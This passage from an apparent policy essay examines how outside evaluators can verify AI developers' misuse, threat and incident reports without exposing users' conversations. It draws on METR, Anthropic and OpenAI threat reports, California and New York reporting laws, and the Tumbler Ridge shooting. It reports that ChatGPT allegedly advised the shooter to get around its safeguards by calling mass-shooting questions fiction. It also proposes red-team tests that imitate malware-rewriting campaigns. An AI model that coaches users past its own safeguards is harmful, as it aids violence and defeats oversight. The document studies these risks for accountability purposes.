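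The objection about authority is the hardest to answer. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners who work inside banks, but those examiners work for a regulator, and a bank can't make them leave. Anthropic has no similar duty to keep METR, and it has turned down outside testing before. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute. Expelling METR would be publicly embarrassing, which gives METR some protection. But Anthropic could restrict METR's access more quietly, for instance by taking longer to answer questions or by deciding that more passages are sensitive.

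Anthropic's October announcement deals with some of this. METR can publish without a veto, and other evaluators will work alongside it. Anthropic also aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. If a law guaranteed access, Gyges's point about revocable authority would mostly no longer apply. The point about social ties still would, because the people who know enough to evaluate AI developers often come from the same small circle.

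### Cotra on publishing the evidence

Cotra worries that the science does not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing", because companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are mostly too vague to prove or disprove. She would rather have outside investigators produce much more concrete evidence and publish as much of it as possible.

Other scientists would still have to trust that an evaluator wasn't lying, but they could check its judgment. They could also tell which evaluators were competent, so a company would find it harder to get away with hiring a friendly one. AI developers could also copy one another's safety methods, which is difficult now because reports seldom give enough detail and private exchanges between competitors are legally awkward.

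The November assessment fell well short of this standard, more by Anthropic's choice than METR's. Cotra doesn't ask for perfection and expects some redactions to protect intellectual property. She cites METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in as an example of what is achievable. METR published an appendix on its methods but not its prompts or code, and she thinks a careful reader can interpret the findings about as well as she can.

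Her argument applies only partly to deployment data. The claim that at most 1 in 1,000,000 conversations gave weapons help is precise enough to verify, unlike most claims about loss of control. But the evidence for it is much harder to publish, because it consists of other people's conversations, and anyone with a search agent can access a redacted transcript on the open web. An evaluator could still publish how it drew its sample, the definitions its readers used, how often they disagreed, and the counts at each stage. It could also add invented conversations that resemble the difficult cases. Outside experts could then judge the method and dispute what the evaluator counted as weapons help, though they would have to take the counts on trust.

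Many readers will rely on an evaluator's conclusion even if they can't check it. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the November assessment led many people to expect very powerful AI sooner, even though Anthropic had removed most of the best evidence.

### The reviewer as a security risk

Each additional reader can leak a conversation, carelessly or on purpose. Attackers can also target the reviewer's organization. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its API keys in March and used up a substantial amount of credits. In May, attackers systematically probed its public systems and tried, unsuccessfully, to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes they got no sensitive information. It treated both incidents as near-misses and increased its spending on security.

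On-site work limits this danger if the conversations never leave the company's machines. An attacker who broke into METR would find the team's notes but not the conversations. This is a good reason for evaluators to use company equipment, but it could also let the company see which files they open and what they search for. A company that knew the evaluators were looking into a particular gap could prepare its explanation, or fix the gap and describe it as an old problem. The evaluators could reduce this risk by copying a broad set of logs into a separate workspace on the company's servers early in the visit, and having somebody outside the safety and product teams control the record of the evaluators' activity there.

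In February 2026, METR published a high-level account of how it protects confidential access and information. Users' conversations would need stricter rules than most company secrets. METR could cancel its stolen key, and a leaked training method loses value as competitors catch up, but nobody can make a leaked conversation about an illness private again. Evaluators who read these conversations should probably keep only codes and counts in their notes, and describe a case in their own words only when a finding depends on it.

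Privacy also makes it harder to check the evaluators' work. Having a second team repeat it would show whether the conclusions were sound, but would double the number of outsiders who had read the conversations. The second team could instead start with the first team's notes and the decision log, then read only the conversations on which the two teams disagreed, plus a few chosen at random to catch mistakes both had made.

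## Testing misuse and incident reports

Developers already publish some of what their investigators find in private conversations. Their misuse reports (Anthropic and OpenAI usually call them threat reports) describe a few cases in detail but reproduce little of what users wrote, so readers must trust much of each account. A reviewer can still test parts of these reports, often without reading any conversations.

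### From a flag to a published case

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* explains that cases begin with a signal from the company's detection tools, its enforcement team, outside intelligence partners or public sources. Investigators then study the activity, try to work out who is behind it, ban the accounts and use what they learn to improve the safeguards.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company handles possible violence. Automated tools flag an account, and trained staff read the flagged conversation and the text around it. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on. A small share of cases gets a deeper investigation, and OpenAI tells the police if it sees an imminent and credible risk to others. Users can appeal.

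Information drops out along the way. The companies' descriptions and finished reports suggest roughly this pattern:

| Step | What drops out | Whom this mainly protects |
|---|---|---|
| First signal | Conversations that nothing flagged | Ordinary users |
| Investigation | Material that staff have no reason to open | Users, and people they mention |
| Account action | Most of the text, since the record needs only the decision and its grounds | The banned user |
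| Sharing with other companies | Whatever they don't need to recognize the attacker | Users and victims |
| Publication | Victims' names, most prompts, leads still in use | Victims and investigations |

In its September 2026 report, Anthropic gives attackers less privacy than their victims. It publishes one Russian-speaking operator's online alias and names the group's malware, but identifies a victim that lost more than 300,000 national identity records only as a North African government technology authority. Withholding the name is fair to the victim, but readers can't ask the victim whether the account is true.

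### What outsiders can confirm

The operator belonged to a suspected Russian espionage group that Anthropic calls GTG-20006. Anthropic reports that the group used Claude to rebuild its malware whenever security products detected it, and that the group broke into companies running hotel Wi-Fi to reach guests with ties to Ukraine. Microsoft described the same hotel method in July. Microsoft's report is good evidence that the attacks happened, but it doesn't show that the attackers used Claude. Because Microsoft published first, a reviewer would also want dated records of what Anthropic had found on its own.

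OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) reports that the company banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts, originating in Russia, that promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" based in Israel. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*, reports that researchers linked to the institute said the affiliation was false. Their statements make the institute look dishonest, but they aren't evidence of who used the ChatGPT accounts.

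| Claim | What an outsider can check | What rests on the company's word |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006 attacked hotel guests | Microsoft's report and samples of the malware | That the same group held the Claude accounts |
| Claude automated much of the group's work | Very little, unless somebody seizes the group's servers | The conversations, and the estimate of how much Claude helped |
| People in Russia used ChatGPT to promote the institute | The institute's publications and its listed researchers | The accounts' origin and the prompts |
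| The company stopped the activity | Whether the attacks or posts continue | Whether the same people opened new accounts |

An outside record is more convincing when it connects an account to an attack. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) links banned accounts to groups that the security firms Proofpoint and Volexity were already tracking. In at least one case, someone had registered a ChatGPT account with an email address that was reportedly also used to send phishing messages. A reviewer could check this by comparing OpenAI's registration record with a security firm's copy of the messages, which would reveal a suspected attacker's email address without exposing any chats.

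Some claims go beyond what a company could learn from prompts alone. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes an October report about a fake research center that Russian operatives ran in Latin America. OpenAI thinks the center's local staff did honest research without knowing whom they worked for. A journalist could test that by interviewing them. In another case, a user asked ChatGPT to write a proposal for a tool that would warn of travel by Uyghur people whom the police considered high-risk. OpenAI acknowledged that it couldn't confirm whether a Chinese government body had ever used such a tool.

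### Why caught cases say little about missed ones

Developers choose which cases to publish, so a rise from 10 published cases one year to 20 the next could reflect more misuse, more investigators or a decision to write up more cases. Even with a complete count of caught cases, a reviewer could learn little about missed ones without also knowing what share of misuse the whole process catches.

A company that catches an attacker may still see only part of what the attacker did. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that threat activity is seldom limited to one platform, and that some actors use different AI models at different stages. An attacker might plan with one company's model and write the code with another's, so neither company sees enough to act.

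The caught cases provide some evidence about how long misuse continues before a developer stops it. Anthropic describes criminals who used a stolen AI key for roughly three weeks to attack further organizations. If a developer shuts down 10 operations a month, and they had been running for three weeks on average, then about 7 operations that it will eventually catch are running at any moment. That figure leaves out every operation the developer will never catch, but it is more informative than the number of bans, and a reviewer can calculate it from the start and shutdown dates of each case.

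### Checks that need little personal data

If the developer shares its case log, including dismissed flags, a reviewer can trace a random sample of cases from flag to outcome without working on the developer's premises. For each case, the log should give the source of the signal, the times of the flag and the decision, the rule involved, the action taken, the result of any appeal, and whether the user came back. None of this requires names or transcripts. If the developer promised to act within a day and did so in all 60 sampled cases, the rule of three puts its failure rate below about 5%. The reviewer would need to read some of the text to judge whether the decisions were right.

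The source of the signal is particularly useful because it lets a reviewer estimate, from a column of codes, how often the developer's own systems catch the cases that outsiders notice. Suppose outsiders reported 40 of 200 cases, and the systems had already flagged 10 of those 40, or a quarter. That rate may not apply to someone quietly asking about toxins, because outsiders mostly notice attacks that leave traces elsewhere.

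Comparing the developer's records with those of other organizations works best if the reviewer starts with the other organizations' records. A security firm could list 50 attacks in which it found signs of the developer's model, for example in files on the attackers' servers. The developer would then report which attacks it already knew about, and since when. The two could compare scrambled email addresses rather than the originals, though this gives only partial protection, because anyone who guesses an address can scramble it and look for a match. Victims can contribute dates and the names of stolen files without showing anyone the files.

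The invented conversations that test a classifier can also test the people and procedures behind it. If a reviewer runs 40 fake campaigns, some spread over several accounts, and the developer catches 30, the estimated detection rate is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 59% to 87%. The staff shouldn't know which accounts are fake, but one senior person should, so that they can stop anyone from reporting a fake case to the police.

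Reviewers can also base tests on published cases. Anthropic says it strengthened its safeguards after every case in the September report. A reviewer could imitate GTG-20006 with a harmless program and a private detector, asking Claude to keep altering the program until the detector no longer recognized it. If Anthropic didn't flag the account, that would be a reason to doubt that the improvements covered this method. The test uses no user data, and surprisingly, developers don't publish such results alongside their case studies.

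### Incident reports to California and New York

Threat reports are voluntary, but the law requires some incident reports. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They must report within 15 days, or within 24 hours to law enforcement if there is an imminent threat, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Starting 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act gives large developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours to report, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026) in The Paypers. California's requirement also covers smaller developers.

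A three-day deadline gets the state involved sooner, but the developer will know less when it files its report. For example, Anthropic's first account of its models' break-ins left out an incident that staff discovered the following month. A large developer covered by both states' laws might file in New York on day 3 and in California on day 15. Someone who could read both reports would see how the developer's account had changed, and that change sometimes reveals more than either report alone.

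California requires very little information about users in incident reports. The law's text, as posted on Counsel Stack, lists four items: the date, the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, a short and plain description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model. A developer can provide all four without naming a user or quoting a conversation, though the description of an unusual event could still identify someone.

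Few people will read these reports. The bill, as reproduced by Sidley, exempts them from the California Public Records Act, so journalists and academics can't get them by filing a request. The public will get an annual anonymized report, which the Office of Emergency Services must start issuing by January 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *California lawmakers pass landmark AI transparency law for frontier models*. If there are only two or three incidents in a year, the office may have to be vague to keep them anonymous.

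Members of the public can also report incidents, so a reviewer who found one could report it directly to the state. But the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the law doesn't protect outside evaluators from retaliation. A developer could respond to a report by ending the reviewer's access.

The law also covers only a small part of misuse. It defines catastrophic risk as involving more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A developer would probably not have to report a user who got weapons help and hurt nobody, so the state's files can't provide the count for the running example.

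Reports of child sexual abuse material contain far more personal data. They may include information about the user and the child as well as the material itself. OpenAI sends them to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American clearinghouse, which passes them to the police. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives a total of 126,597 such reports for January to June 2026. A reviewer could compare that total with NCMEC's count without seeing any of the material. OpenAI may report the same user or file several times, so the total isn't a count of offenders.

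### The banned account in Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people, six of them children, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then killed herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police. OpenAI's vice president of global policy later wrote to Canada's AI minister that an automated system had detected the account and that human reviewers had not found "credible and imminent planning" that met the company's threshold for a referral (O'Leary, 2026).

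British Columbia disputes part of this account. Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* that the province is suing OpenAI. The province alleges that the review team recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), but that the company's leaders refused. No court has tested the allegation, but a reviewer could test it with a dated record of who recommended what.

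OpenAI banned Van Rootselaar, but she opened a second account, which the company discovered only after her name became public. To a reviewer tracing the case in the summer of 2025, it would have looked like a success, because the system had flagged the account, a person had read the conversations, and OpenAI had banned the user. A case file that ends with the ban can't show whether the ban worked, and it may also leave out how the model behaved. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) recounts a Mother Jones report that ChatGPT had advised her to get around its safeguards by describing mass shootings as fictional or hypothetical.

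### Reviewing the threshold

OpenAI has loosened its criteria, so a user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before the company will consider a referral. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account under the new rules. She also wrote that the company had begun refining the criteria with outside experts several months earlier, which was probably before the attack. In her letter, she doesn't mention anyone applying the new criteria to accounts OpenAI had already banned. If staff had done that in time, they might have told the police about Van Rootselaar.

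Rechecking closed cases, at least the most serious ones, seems worth the effort whenever the threshold changes. This reduces user privacy because the developer has to keep those conversations.

It is easy to see in hindsight that one account should have led to a call. A fairer test would be to give a panel of threat-assessment and mental-health specialists, say, 200 closed cases from just above and just below the threshold, with the names removed, and ask which ones they would refer without knowing what happened next. The reviewer could then compare the panel's decisions with the company's, and count how many of the 200 cases would go to the police under the old rules and under the new ones. The panel would have to read disturbing and very personal text, but only from users whom staff had already investigated.

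### What the authorities saw

OpenAI contacted the RCMP after the shooting (Vancouver Sun, *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT*, 2026) and later gave the police the second account, but it refused the province's request for the chat history. OpenAI's policy (2026) is to give governments user data only in response to valid legal process or in an emergency that threatens death or serious injury, so the company could defend refusing an informal request.

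OpenAI's treatment of British Columbia's privacy regulator is harder to defend on the same grounds. According to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026), the regulator asked in February for information about OpenAI's policies and Van Rootselaar's interactions with its applications. It opened an investigation in June after OpenAI didn't comply, and issued a formal order in September. OpenAI is now challenging that order in court. More than eight months after its first request, the regulator was still waiting for the documents.

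The families' and province's lawsuits have produced more. On 3 December, Jacqueline Scott Corley, a federal judge in California, ordered that most of the chat logs be released on 8 December. OpenAI had objected, citing British Columbia's privacy law, the police investigation and the Stored Communications Act. Corley found that OpenAI hadn't shown the Act applies to ChatGPT, and noted that neither the RCMP nor the province had asked for secrecy, The Canadian Press reported. She held back conversations with advice on weapons and explosives, which the parties may file under seal. Sealing would let the court read the conversations that a reviewer testing a weapons claim would most want to see, but would keep them from the public.

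This is far more disclosure than a safety review would need, and it came after eight deaths. It also concerns one user who had died, so it is a weak precedent for disclosing the chats of living people whom nobody has accused of anything.

### The privacy case against a lower threshold

With a lower threshold, a developer would send the police the names and conversations of many more people who were never going to hurt anyone. Suppose a developer's staff confirm alarming violent content in 10,000 accounts in a year, and 5 of those users will attack somebody. Under a strict rule, the developer refers 100 accounts, including 2 of the 5 attackers. Under a looser rule, it refers 5,000, including 4 of the attackers. The looser rule would give the police a chance to stop two more attacks, but the developer would also report 4,898 more harmless people.

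Those people might be novelists, teenagers showing off, or patients frightened by their own thoughts. A police visit can be dangerous for someone in a mental-health crisis. If users learn that a chatbot may report them, some will stop confiding in it, including a few it might have talked out of violence. The police would also have 50 times as many reports to read and could overlook the serious ones.

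The numbers are invented, and the argument depends on them. If the looser rule referred 300 accounts instead of 5,000 and still included 4 attackers, most people would probably accept it. A reviewer can apply a rule to closed cases to find out how many more users it would refer. The number of attacks it would prevent is much harder to estimate, because attacks are rare.

Developers could also refer a case in stages. O'Leary promised direct points of contact with Canadian police. A developer could describe a borderline case to such a contact without naming the user, then identify the user only if the officer thought the danger was real. This would be too slow for an attack that seemed hours away, but the decision on Van Rootselaar's account came eight months before the shooting.

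Narcity's *OpenAI failed to respect privacy laws, probe finds* reports that Philippe Dufresne, Canada's privacy commissioner, has asked what duty companies should have to disclose such risks to the authorities and suggested that Parliament may take up the question. Legislators would need to know how often companies already make such disclosures. OpenAI's transparency page reports 28 emergency requests from governments in the first half of 2026, but it doesn't include the number of users OpenAI itself reported to the police over possible violence. OpenAI could publish that number without identifying anyone.
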